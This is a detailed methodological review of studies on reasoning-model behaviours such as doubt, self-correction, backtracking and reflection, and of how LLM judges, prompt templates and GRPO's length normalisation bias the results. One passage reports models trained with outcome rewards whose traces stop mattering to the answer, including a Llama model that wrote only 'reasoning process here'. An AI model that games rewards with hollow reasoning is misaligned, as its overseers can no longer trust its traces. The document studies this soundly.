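The table shows how common each behaviour was on MATH-500, followed by accuracy and lift (accuracy with the behaviour minus accuracy without it) for all 8,282 text traces.

| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Ordinary models | Correct with it | Correct without it | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting knowledge | 78.9% | 74.4% | 90.8% | 10.5% | +80.3 |
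| Well-matched confidence | 66.1% | 67.9% | 99.6% | 20.0% | +79.6 |
| Self-awareness | 52.6% | 36.8% | 95.2% | 42.5% | +52.7 |
| Self-correction | 54.6% | 12.5% | 71.3% | 58.9% | +12.4 |
| Hypothesis testing | 42.8% | 12.8% | 62.7% | 61.7% | +1.0 |
| Expressed doubt | 43.5% | 8.1% | 51.4% | 65.3% | −13.9 |

Reasoning models expressed doubt about five times as often as ordinary models, but their confidence was no better matched to their reasoning. On MMLU-Pro the match was slightly worse (40.9% against 46.7%). Results for the image models were similar, with a lift of +72.2 for well-matched confidence and −16.1 for expressed doubt. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning mostly amplifies behaviours that do not predict success.

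Reasoning models write more, which gives them more room for doubt and self-correction. But among text traces of similar length, they still showed more of both in every one of five word-count bands except the shortest. Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for this difference. When two versions of the open model OLMo-3 had been trained only to imitate example answers, the one being trained as a reasoning model expressed doubt in 33.1% of its traces, compared with 1.0% for the other.

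Pooling the models makes the link between doubt and error look weaker than it is within each type. The lift is −14.5 among reasoning models and −24.4 among ordinary ones, but −13.9 for both together. For the image models, the corresponding figures are −30.2, −24.8 and −16.1. Reasoning models express doubt more often and are also more accurate on most of the benchmarks, so they add many correct answers to the responses that express doubt.

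### Eight attempts at each problem

Question difficulty could also explain the results. In a test of this, a reasoning version and an ordinary version of Qwen3-4B answered 250 MATH-500 problems eight times each. The difference reported is the accuracy of traces with a behaviour minus the accuracy of traces without it, calculated for each problem and averaged over all problems that had traces of both kinds. The pooled columns below cover all text models of each type and all three text benchmarks.

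| Behaviour | Reasoning: pooled | Reasoning: same problem | Ordinary: pooled | Ordinary: same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-matched confidence | +76.2 | +30.5 | +83.2 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +16.5 | +26.7 | +5.5 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +0.6 | +4.8 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Expressed doubt | −14.5 | +0.6 | −24.4 | −9.4 |

On a given problem, the reasoning model's doubtful traces are about as accurate as its others (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +3.4 points). The link between doubt and error in the pooled data probably arises because hard problems cause both. In the ordinary model, doubt still goes with lower accuracy. Self-correction looks better within problems than in the pooled data, perhaps because models correct themselves more on hard problems, which they also get wrong more often.

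The figure for well-matched confidence falls by more than half in the reasoning model and by over a third in the ordinary one. Some of this drop comes from the change of models and benchmarks. A separate run on MATH-500 alone gave a pooled lift of about 59 points for models of this size, which is a fairer starting point for the comparison than 76 or 83.

The rest of the fall doesn't measure how much difficulty contributed, because the average also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose six of eight traces on a problem are right and the judge labels four of those six as having well-matched confidence. Traces with the label are then right every time and the others half the time, a difference of 50 points. On an easier problem where all eight traces are right, the difference is zero whichever traces get the label. The average over the two problems is 25 points, although no wrong answer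 received the label. Qwen3-4B gets most MATH-500 problems right, so this average would be modest even if the label followed correctness very closely.

### The judge had the answer key

The label follows correctness very closely. Of the 4,362 text traces that the judge labelled as having well-matched confidence, only about 17 were wrong. There were about 3,150 wrong traces in total, so roughly one wrong trace in 180 received the label.

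Under the paper's definition, a model that sounds unsure about a weak argument has well-matched confidence, even if its answer is wrong. Yet the judge found expressed doubt in 30.8% of wrong traces, or about 970, and gave almost none of these the confidence label. In some of them, the model may have voiced doubt halfway through and then answered with great certainty, in which case the judge was right to withhold the label. But it seems unlikely that this happened in nearly all of them.

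A model can also reason well and sound confident throughout, yet make one slip that is hard to spot. Stronger models can be expected to make more errors of this kind. But on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, the judge labelled confidence as well matched in 793 correct answers from seven leading models and in only one of their roughly 460 wrong answers.

The likely explanation is that the answer key influenced the judge's other labels. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's full output. In a single reply, it reported whether the trace reached the correct conclusion, whether the steps were valid and whether the confidence fitted the reasoning. LLM judges are known to overlook broken steps and go by the final result, a bias that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists as "fallacy oversight". Self-awareness shows a similar pattern. The judge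 found it in 56.7% of correct text traces and 4.6% of incorrect ones. It also found it in about half of the reasoning models' traces on MATH-500, even though those problems normally contain everything needed to solve them. The judge seems to have given favourable labels to traces it considered good overall.

None of this proves that the answer key caused the pattern, but the lift can't rule that out, because the lift depends only on how often right and wrong traces get the label. If a judge ignored tone and gave the label at random to 84.7% of right traces and 0.6% of wrong ones, the lift would still be about 80 points.

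The paper's checks on the judge do not test whether seeing the answer key biases its labels. The paper compares GPT-4o with three other LLM judges on 600 traces and reports a kappa between 0.56 and 0.81 for well-matched confidence. It also reports a manual check of 120 traces, which agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of 720 labels. These checks can catch careless or eccentric labelling, but if every judge has the key and favours right answers, that shared bias will make the judges agree more. Randomly flipping up to 20% of the labels left the lift for well-matched confidence at about 48 points, but leakage from the key would not be random.

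Comparing traces for the same problem doesn't help either. All eight traces share an answer key, but some match it and others don't. A judge influenced by correctness will favour the matching ones, which creates a difference in ratings on every problem with mixed results.

Seeing the answer key is less likely to bias a judge's rating of expressed doubt, because the judge mainly has to notice phrases such as "I'm not sure". Word counts, which a key cannot influence, also link doubt to wrong answers. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) reports that "might" and "could" were more frequent in models' explanations of wrong answers than of right ones, though harder questions could explain that too. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Doubt was still a poor warning sign, because three-quarters of the wrong answers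 contained no hedge.

### Lucky guesses

Nyandwi and colleagues offer one argument that the confidence label measures more than correctness. The judge also marked lucky guesses, meaning right answers with wrong or irrelevant reasoning. If the confidence label only reflected correctness, lucky guesses should have received it as often as other right answers. For the text models, 3.4% of lucky guesses received the label, compared with 95.9% of traces with sound reasoning. For the image models, the figures were 7.6% and 94.7%.

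So the judge did not simply copy the answer key. But it labelled lucky guesses and well-matched confidence in the same reply, so calling the reasoning bad may have led it to lower its other ratings. It also found expressed doubt in 44.9% of the text models' lucky guesses. Doubt is appropriate when a model is guessing, so many of these traces should have been labelled as having well-matched confidence.

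The argument also covers only right answers, while the suspicious finding is that the label almost never appears among wrong ones. Both results would follow if the judge gave the label only to traces that were right for good reasons. The label would then be related to reasoning quality, as the authors maintain, but it would still have a huge lift by construction.

Another test has the same gap. Simple classifiers were trained to predict the judge's labels from Qwen3-4B's internal activations. Among right answers, they could distinguish traces with well-matched confidence from the rest fairly well. This could not be repeated for wrong answers, because the judge had labelled confidence as well matched in only about 4 of 238 wrong answers from the reasoning model and 2 of 305 from the ordinary one.

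### Hiding the key

The paper and its appendices report no labelling by a judge that had not seen the correct answer. A simple experiment would be to have the judge relabel the same traces with that answer removed from the prompt. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses this design for a different kind of information. Its judges rated the same answer with and without seeing other responses attributed to people, so any systematic difference came from the added context.

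An LLM judge can label reasoning fairly well without the answer key. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Claude Opus 5 decided whether answers contained any real reasoning, without seeing the reference answer or a score. Its kappas with two human raters were 0.71 and 0.72, slightly higher than the raters' kappa with each other (0.67). That task is easier than judging whether an answer's confidence fits its argument.

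Removing the answer key may not make the judge blind, though, because it can try to solve the problem itself. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that had to find false answers without a reference wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, but 20% when it saw the answer alone. When it saw the question, the judge apparently formed its own view of the right answer and marked against that, although the two prompts also differed in wording. The risk is greater with MATH-500, because its problems are public and a judge may have seen them in training.

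Testing the judge with a false answer key would also be useful. If the judge starts giving the confidence label to traces that match the wrong key, the key must be influencing it. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because judges sometimes ignore the key. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade strictly by the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's fell by only about two points, so it would be a better judge for this test.

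A good version of the experiment would therefore have a judge label each trace three times, given the true answer key, a false key and no key. The judge should assess only confidence, and the problems should include some it can't solve. Cutting each trace off before its final answer would also help. A few hundred traces should go to human readers who don't know the answers, since LLM judges can also err in the other direction. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that weaker judges often overrate wrong answers when the reasoning is fluent.

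The share of wrong traces that get the label matters most. If a blind judge still gave the label to 84.7% of right text traces, but to 30% of wrong ones instead of 0.6%, the lift would be about 56 points. At 60%, it would be about 31. A real link could easily remain under blind judging but be much smaller than 80 points.

### Changing the prompt

In a preliminary experiment, Nyandwi and colleagues tried to change the behaviour directly. One prompt told the Qwen3-4B reasoning model to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the right framework for the problem and recognise missing information. Another told it to express doubt at every step.

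| Benchmark | Doubt prompt | No added prompt | Confidence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 80.2% | 84.8% | 90.6% |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 46.3% | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| GPQA | 45.6% | 49.1% | 49.8% |

These scores depend on the final answers, so leakage into the behaviour labels can't affect them. The differences on GPQA are small enough to be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. The paper cautions that each prompt changes several things at once. On MATH-500, the confidence prompt raised the share of traces with well-matched confidence by only 3.4 points, which is too little to account for a 5.8-point gain in accuracy. The prompt's advice to find the right framework may have contributed more to the gain.

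The doubt prompt made the model express doubt in nearly every trace and lowered its accuracy. Among traces for the same MATH-500 problem, however, unprompted doubt had no link with accuracy. Constant prompted doubt probably distracts the model, and its effect is weak evidence about doubt that arises from the problem.

### An exam with an irrelevant passage

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, changed the questions instead. The study used 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer, and added a second version of each containing a red herring, a passage (typically 37 words) that looks relevant but does not affect the solution. Each of 38 models answered both versions of every problem five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one, which gave 45,402 scored responses. Because both versions contain the same problem, neither its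 difficulty nor anything a model remembers about it can explain a difference between the model's responses to the two versions.

Without the red herring, the models got 58.7% of answers right. Adding it lowered accuracy by 12.3 points (standard error 2.7), and 37 of the 38 models did worse. An LLM judge with the answer key graded most responses. Showing the judge the key is less of a concern when it only has to decide whether an answer matches. A second judge agreed with the first on 97.6% of a sample. Among the 7,434 responses that a fixed rule could grade instead of a judge, accuracy fell by 21 points.

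In a separate call, Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The red-herring passage had reduced the number of correct answers by about a fifth, so difficulty ratings should have risen if they reflected its effect. They fell by 0.181 points (standard error 0.100, p = 0.071). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.38 to +0.02, so the fall may be chance and the paper's title overstates the result, but a sizeable rise is very unlikely.

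This comparison avoids the leak because the models supplied the ratings themselves, so no judge had to interpret their tone. But a difficulty rating given before starting a problem differs from confidence in a finished answer. A model might rate a problem as easy, then run into trouble and express doubt while solving it. Akimitsu did not measure doubt in the responses, so the result doesn't contradict Nyandwi and colleagues.

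Akimitsu also reports that the red herring lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the problems the models rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those they rated hardest. Part of this gap arises because a model can't do worse on a problem it never solves. Such cases made up 42% of the hardest-rated group and 14% of the easiest. Without them, the pattern is weaker and no longer significant at the 5% level.

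The exam provides one more reason to doubt the 80-point lift. When Akimitsu asked for explanations on the altered problems, the final answer followed from the stated reasoning in 84.6% of responses, but only 49.1% were correct, so at least about 70% of the wrong answers followed from their reasoning. This judge also had the answer key, which shows that a judge that knows an answer is wrong can still credit its coherence when asked specifically about it. Coherent reasoning can still be weak, and most of these models are larger than the ones Nyandwi and colleagues tested. But if wrong answers are so often coherent, the confidence behind them should fit the reasoning in more than 0.6% of cases.

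## Backtracking and self-checking: example traces, length and the wording of the prompt

Some models gain far more from reinforcement learning than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two open models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way on Countdown puzzles with three or four starting numbers. Both started with low accuracy. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

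Qwen's accuracy began to climb around step 30, and its answers became much longer at the same time. It also checked its results (verification) and abandoned failing approaches (backtracking) more often. Llama did little of either throughout training. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted both behaviours, along with setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Even before training, Qwen showed more of all four than Llama.

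The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviours that already occur in successful attempts, so a model that never backtracks has no backtracking to strengthen. But with only two models, almost any other difference between them could explain the result equally well. Qwen may be better at arithmetic, or may have seen more prompts of this kind in training.

The counts also miss some of the behaviour. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another without comment. It was still testing its answers, but a judge looking for explicit checks would have found fewer.

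### Priming Llama with example traces

Gandhi and colleagues then changed Llama's behaviour directly through priming, a short round of fine-tuning on example traces before reinforcement learning. They instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write traces that used certain behaviours and avoided the rest. For each set of traces, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama on 1,000 examples and then applied the same reinforcement learning as before.

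| Example traces | Explanation under test | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking alone, with one of the other behaviours, or with all three | Llama is too weak to learn the game | Large gains, with Llama matching or passing Qwen |
| Empty trace | Practice with the puzzles and the answer layout is enough | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder tokens, matched in length to the traces with all four behaviours | Longer output is enough | About 30–35% |
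| All four behaviours, but only wrong solutions | Llama learns from Claude's correct solutions | Same as with correct solutions |

The first row shows that Llama can learn the game. Because the experiment compares copies of one model, differences between Qwen's and Llama's original training can't explain the gain. However, all five sets in that row include backtracking, so they only show what happens when other behaviours accompany it. They also don't separate backtracking from verification very well, because a solver can only abandon a dead end in Countdown after noticing that the numbers don't reach the target, and noticing this is a form of checking.

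Llama did about as well after priming with empty or placeholder traces as it did without priming, so neither practice with the puzzles nor extra tokens were enough to improve it. Priming with empty traces also harmed Qwen, which stopped showing the behaviours it had shown before.

The traces in the last row, which is the most surprising, were wrong only in their final answers. Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. A trace can correctly work out that 30 − 25 = 5 and 5 + 3 = 8, then miss the last step, 8 × 4. A model can still learn arithmetic and a sensible way to search from this trace. Claude also probably failed more often on harder puzzles, so the wrong traces may contain more searching than the correct ones. The result rules out correct solutions as the source of the gain, but it doesn't rule out useful mathematical content.

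Correct solutions seem to matter more on other tasks. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) includes a similar test on mathematics problems with pictures. In that test, a small Qwen model primed with correct traces and then trained with reinforcement learning averaged 50.8. With only wrong traces it averaged 48.3, slightly below the 48.8 from reinforcement learning without any priming.

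### A better comparison than placeholders

A placeholder trace lacks backtracking and checking, but it also lacks arithmetic and readable sentences. If it fails to help, the lack of any of these could be the reason. A better comparison would be a fluent trace of the same length that reaches a solution without backtracking or checking.

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) comes closer to this by varying the number of backtracks in the example traces. On Countdown puzzles with four to six numbers, all three models tested did best with exactly one backtrack. They did worse with none, which supports Gandhi and colleagues, since those traces still contained real solutions. Harder puzzles needed more backtracks, while on the easiest of the three tasks, backtracking in the examples generally lowered performance. Extra backtracks also make a trace longer, so this experiment doesn't fully separate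 the effects of backtracking and length.

Too much backtracking can hurt partly because a model imitates the whole trace, including the mistakes that come before the corrections. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* compares a Countdown model trained on search traces with one trained only on correct answers. The model trained on search traces copied inefficient search paths from its training data, many of which the other model avoided.

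### Mathematics text with and without the behaviours

Priming used Countdown traces to improve performance on Countdown. To test whether more general material would work, Gandhi and colleagues used OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. A larger Qwen model sorted pages by whether they showed the four behaviours, then rewrote them as a question, a thought process and an answer. This produced two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the behaviours and one with very few.

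After further training on the rich set, Llama improved on Countdown about as much as Qwen had. The other set gave only a limited improvement. That set is a better control than placeholders because both sets contain the same amount of real mathematics in the same format. The same model rewrote both sets, so a general benefit from Qwen's writing style can't explain the difference.

The content of the two sets may still differ. Pages on which someone checks a result are more likely to be worked solutions than definitions, which contain little to check. The researchers also used different rewriting instructions for the two sets, and explicitly asked for the behaviours in the rich set. To isolate the behaviours, they could have had the model rewrite the same pages twice, once with checking and backtracking and once without.

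Training on mathematical text first can greatly increase this Llama model's gains from reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. Without extra mathematical text, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 6.8%. When the model had first been trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web text, accuracy rose from 6.0% to 14.8%. With a further round of training on questions joined to their answers, it rose from 0.1% to 20.7%. They didn't select any of this text for backtracking or checking. These behaviours may well help on Countdown, which needs little mathematical knowledge, while knowledge matters more on ordinary mathematics problems.

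### "Wait", "recheck" and other reflective phrases

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, drew attention to reflective phrases when its developers reported an "aha moment" in its traces. Many readers concluded that reinforcement learning had created the ability to reflect.

Liu and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They gave six base models 500 competition problems and found reflection in nearly all of the models. One was DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. On a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "awkward silence" and then "Wait, I'm overthinking." Reinforcement learning made this existing behaviour more common.

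These phrases are hard to count reliably. The authors searched for only 15 expressions, such as "recheck" and "think again", and left out "wait" and "try again" because these so often gave false positives. Even the short list gave some. In one answer, the model planned to increase a number and "check again", meaning that it would test the next value, not review its work. An LLM judge made a similar mistake when a model looking for a multiple of both 3 and 4 moved from 496 to 492. The authors therefore counted a case only when the word list and the judge agreed.

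Vocabulary also differs between model families. Qwen models often wrote "re-evaluate" and "verify again", which never appeared in the DeepSeek models' answers, while Llama models tended to write "think again". Comparing models using a word list will therefore partly measure these differences in vocabulary. Kim and colleagues used a list of 27 entries, including "however" and "ok", so it covers more kinds of reflection but also counts much ordinary prose.

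### Do reflective answers do better?

Liu and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were more accurate when they contained reflection. They took the questions on which the model reflected in at least one of eight answers, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate than the others.

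Question difficulty can't explain this, and unlike Nyandwi and colleagues' judge, this one had no access to the correct answer. But the share of questions is a poor measure of the link, because reflective answers would come out ahead by chance on up to half of the questions even if reflection made no difference. The difference on each question is also noisy. If 10 of the 100 answers contain reflection and the model is right half the time, the standard error is about 17 percentage points. The result is compatible with no link or a modest positive one. An average difference with a margin of error would have been more useful.

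In work on image problems, reflective phrases became more common, but the answers containing them did not improve to match. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* uses 16 answers to each question in the MathVision benchmark to compare Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two models that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Frequency of reflective phrases | Accuracy when they appear | Overall MathVision score |
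|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.07 | 20.17 | 24.87 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6.59 | 18.98 | 26.61 |
| MM-Eureka | 11.98 | 18.68 | 28.36 |

Overall accuracy rose as the phrases became more common, so a chart of the two would make reflection look helpful. The accuracy of the reflective answers fell slightly, from 20.17 to 18.68, but this doesn't show that reflection does harm, because the models may reflect mainly on hard questions. The two figures are also hard to compare, because a model that reflects twice as often is likely to do so on a different mix of questions.

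The paper also has an experiment that avoids this problem. It used two sets of 10,000 correct traces from a larger model, one containing only traces with reflective phrases and the other chosen at random from all the correct traces. The small model was fine-tuned on one set or the other, then trained with reinforcement learning, and did better with the random traces. The sets had the same size and source, but their questions may have differed in difficulty or subject.

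d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for something more specific than a phrase: a point at which a model drops one strategy and adopts another. They collected over a million traces from Qwen and Llama models during reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. An LLM judge labelled the changes of strategy and agreed well with the majority view of human labellers (kappa 0.79). Only about 6.3% of traces contained such a change. Changes did not become more common with training, and traces with them were usually less accurate.

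Prompted reconsideration gave a better result. Researchers had a model answer once, then again after an added sentence telling it to stop and reconsider. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points when the model had been uncertain the first time. The researchers chose when to add the sentence, whereas a model may change strategy on its own mainly when it is already struggling. However, the second pass also gives the model another attempt, so attributing the gain to reconsidering would require a comparison with a second pass that has a neutral sentence in the same place.

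### A prompt template can hide ability

All these experiments place the question inside a template, and a base model can be very sensitive to it. Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen models that had been trained on a lot of mathematics. DeepSeek's R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant first thinks between special tags and then answers. Qwen's own template asks the model to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. In the last condition, the model received only the question. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning:

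| Base model | R1 template | Qwen template | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.9% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 26.5% | 38.2% |

The larger model scored zero with the R1 template but solved 69% of MATH-500 problems when given only the question. The authors suspect that Qwen's developers trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make any template unfamiliar. The Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, were more likely to answer the question, instead of just continuing the text, when given the R1 template.

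Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller Qwen model with reinforcement learning under each template. With suitable training questions, it reached about 40% in every case. The apparent gain was therefore about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen template and 7 with the question only. Most of the 32 points came from recovering ability that the R1 template had hidden.

A template can do the same to behaviour. Suppose an unfamiliar template makes a base model produce nonsense in 80% of its attempts. In the other 20%, it gets 35% of answers right and checks its work 40% of the time, and checking makes no difference to accuracy. Now suppose that training only teaches the model to respond properly to the template:

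| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proper attempts | 20% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 7% | 35% |
| Attempts with checking | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy with checking | 35% | 35% |
| Accuracy without checking | 4.6% | 35% |

Training makes the model no better at mathematics and no more inclined to check when it attempts a problem. Accuracy and checking both increase fivefold because fewer of its attempts are nonsense, which can make it seem that training created a useful habit. Even before training, checking has a lift of about 30 points, because every nonsense attempt counts as an attempt without checking. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't remove this lift, since the model produces both nonsense and proper attempts on each question. It would help to count behaviours only in proper attempts and to test the base model with several templates.

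### Using the same prompt for both models

A common precaution is to give the base model and the trained model the same prompt, as *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) does. Using the same prompt prevents a difference in wording from directly causing a difference in behaviour, but it can put the base model at a disadvantage, because the trained model has had thousands of chances to adapt to that prompt during training.

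After reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues' 1.5B model solved 74.2% of MATH-500 problems with the Qwen template. The base model solved 33.0% with the same template, which suggests a gain of 41 points, but it solved 61.8% when it received only the question. Comparing each model under the prompt that suits it gives a gain of 12 points.

Kim and colleagues studied the same two models, giving the base model only the question and the trained model the Qwen template. This gives a more realistic estimate of the gain in accuracy, but the template could be why the trained model used fewer reflective phrases.

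Their second experiment makes that unlikely. They trained Qwen2.5-3B themselves and prompted both versions with the question alone. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.9% to 63.6%, and reflective phrases again became rarer. In the trained models, right answers also contained fewer of these phrases than wrong ones at every difficulty level.

The template might also explain the original difference between Qwen and Llama on Countdown. The two models had identical training, but the same prompt may have suited Qwen better. If so, priming might have helped Llama mainly by getting it used to the layout. The empty and placeholder traces are evidence against this, because they also gave Llama practice with the layout and did not help. Repeating the original comparison under several prompts would test whether Qwen stays ahead.

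### Length can grow because of the training formula

Reflection and accuracy can also rise together because answers get longer. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, encourages long wrong answers. It samples several answers to each question and scores each one relative to the group. The formula then divides that score by the answer's length:

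push on each token = score of the answer / number of tokens in the answer

If a wrong answer has a score of −1, each token gets a push of −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer but only −0.00025 in a 4,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones, and wrong answers tend to grow. Among right answers, training favours the short ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger positive push. In the paper's experiments, removing the division by length, along with a related adjustment for question difficulty, made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy.

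Longer answers have more room for phrases such as "recheck", so the formula alone can make reflection more common. The same division appears in five public implementations of PPO, another reinforcement-learning method, including one in the software library that Gandhi and colleagues used. They trained Qwen and Llama in the same way, so the division can't by itself explain why Qwen did better, but it may explain some of the growth in the length of Qwen's answers.

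### Does the answer depend on the trace?

If a behaviour in the trace is to improve the answer, the answer has to depend on the trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting traces short. After each token, they made the model answer immediately and recorded the probability of the answer that it had given after the full trace. Their measure, causal importance, is

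causal importance = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, p_k is the probability of that answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. Causal importance is therefore zero if the answer's probability is 90% before the model starts writing and stays there throughout, and high if the answer becomes likely only near the end.

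Qwen2.5-3B was trained with reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle and short problem. Causal importance fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On these tasks, the model had largely settled on an answer before writing the trace. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number-placement puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the prompt template.

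In a further condition, the model trained on the same tasks with instructions to answer directly, without a trace. The tasks were scored on causal importance and on whether another model could work out the answer from the trace alone. On tasks that scored below 0.15 on both measures, training with a trace gave final accuracy 0.053 lower than training without one, on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks with a high score on either measure, training with a trace gave accuracy 0.18 higher.

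Training a model without a trace is a useful check on any link between behaviour and accuracy. If the model does just as well, backtracking or self-checking in the trace can't be the reason for its accuracy, even if both increased during training.

Countdown passes the check, because causal importance rose there during training. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, in which placeholder traces failed. Causal importance also rose on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, from 0.23 to 0.51, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. The doubts about whether traces matter therefore apply mainly to tasks where the model can find a shortcut to the answer, such as rotating a grid of numbers.

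Yu and colleagues also found that priming can make a model rely more on its trace. They chose eight tasks on which causal importance was close to zero and primed the model with traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without priming. Larger sets of examples also raised accuracy, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. But the examples showed the model how to solve the tasks, so the gain in accuracy may not have come from greater reliance on the trace. When Yu and colleagues instead rewarded the model directly for causal importance, its answers came to depend more on the trace, but accuracy stayed about the same.

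Causal importance is measured for the whole trace, so a high score could come entirely from the arithmetic, with phrases like "wait, let me check" contributing nothing. To test a particular behaviour, researchers would have to remove only the passages that show it and let the model continue, as Feng and colleagues did with abandoned branches.

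## Dialogue-like reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ: regression controls and steering

A trace that raises an objection, answers it and tries something else can read like several people talking. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that this is part of the reason reasoning models do well. In their account, a model such as DeepSeek-R1 simulates a discussion among perspectives with different temperaments and expertise, and the disagreement helps it reach the right answer, much as a varied team can outperform one person. (The lead author is Junsol Kim, not the Kim who compared reinforcement learning with distillation.)

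The paper came out in January 2026 and later appeared at ICML. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), a *Science* essay that shares two authors with the paper, repeats the claim about accuracy. The evidence consists of a regression, a mediation analysis and a steering experiment, plus some training experiments with written dialogues, which are discussed later.

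### Four conversational behaviours

An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted how often each trace showed these behaviours:

- Question-answering: the trace poses a question and later answers it ("Why...? Because...").
- Perspective shift: the trace moves to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach.
- Conflict of perspectives: the trace disagrees with or corrects something said earlier ("Wait, that can't be right...").
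- Reconciliation: the trace combines or resolves conflicting views ("So perhaps both are true if...").

The judge also counted 12 social roles from sociologist Robert Bales's 1950 scheme for studying small groups. The paper groups these into asking, giving, positive roles (such as agreeing) and negative roles (such as disagreeing or showing tension).

These definitions overlap heavily with behaviours that other researchers describe without reference to conversation. "Wait, that can't be right" is an ordinary self-correction, and moving to a different approach is close to backtracking. In one annotated Countdown trace, a passage lists four sums and notes each time that the result isn't 14. The judge counted four question-answer exchanges, four perspective shifts, four conflicts and four verifications, although the passage contains no question. So a high score can mean that a model is arguing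 with itself, or just that it is solving the problem by trial and error.

### Six models and 8,262 problems

The problems came from six existing benchmarks, with topics including logic, mathematics, science, murder mysteries and following instructions. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, answered them, as did four ordinary models: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-32B and two Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B are useful comparisons because they share a base model with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ respectively. The models were all prompted to reason step by step before answering, so the ordinary models produced reasoning traces too.

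The judge saw only the trace, not the question or the correct answer. This avoids the problem with Nyandwi and colleagues' confidence label, whose judge saw the correct answer.

Kim and colleagues checked the counts with the intraclass correlation, which measures agreement on counts roughly as kappa does for labels. It is 1 when two raters' counts rise and fall together perfectly, and the version they used doesn't penalise a rater who always counts a few more than the other. Gemini's agreement with GPT-5.2 was between 0.80 and 0.91 for the four behaviours. Agreement with human ratings was lower for question-answering (0.63), reconciliation (0.66) and perspective shifts (0.74), but good for conflicts (0.86). The counts are therefore reasonably reliable, but this doesn't show whether "conversation" is the right name for what the judge counted.

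### Reasoning models converse more

The main regression looks like the one introduced earlier for accuracy, but its outcome is different:

behaviour_im = b_m + g·log(length_im) + problem effect_i + error_im

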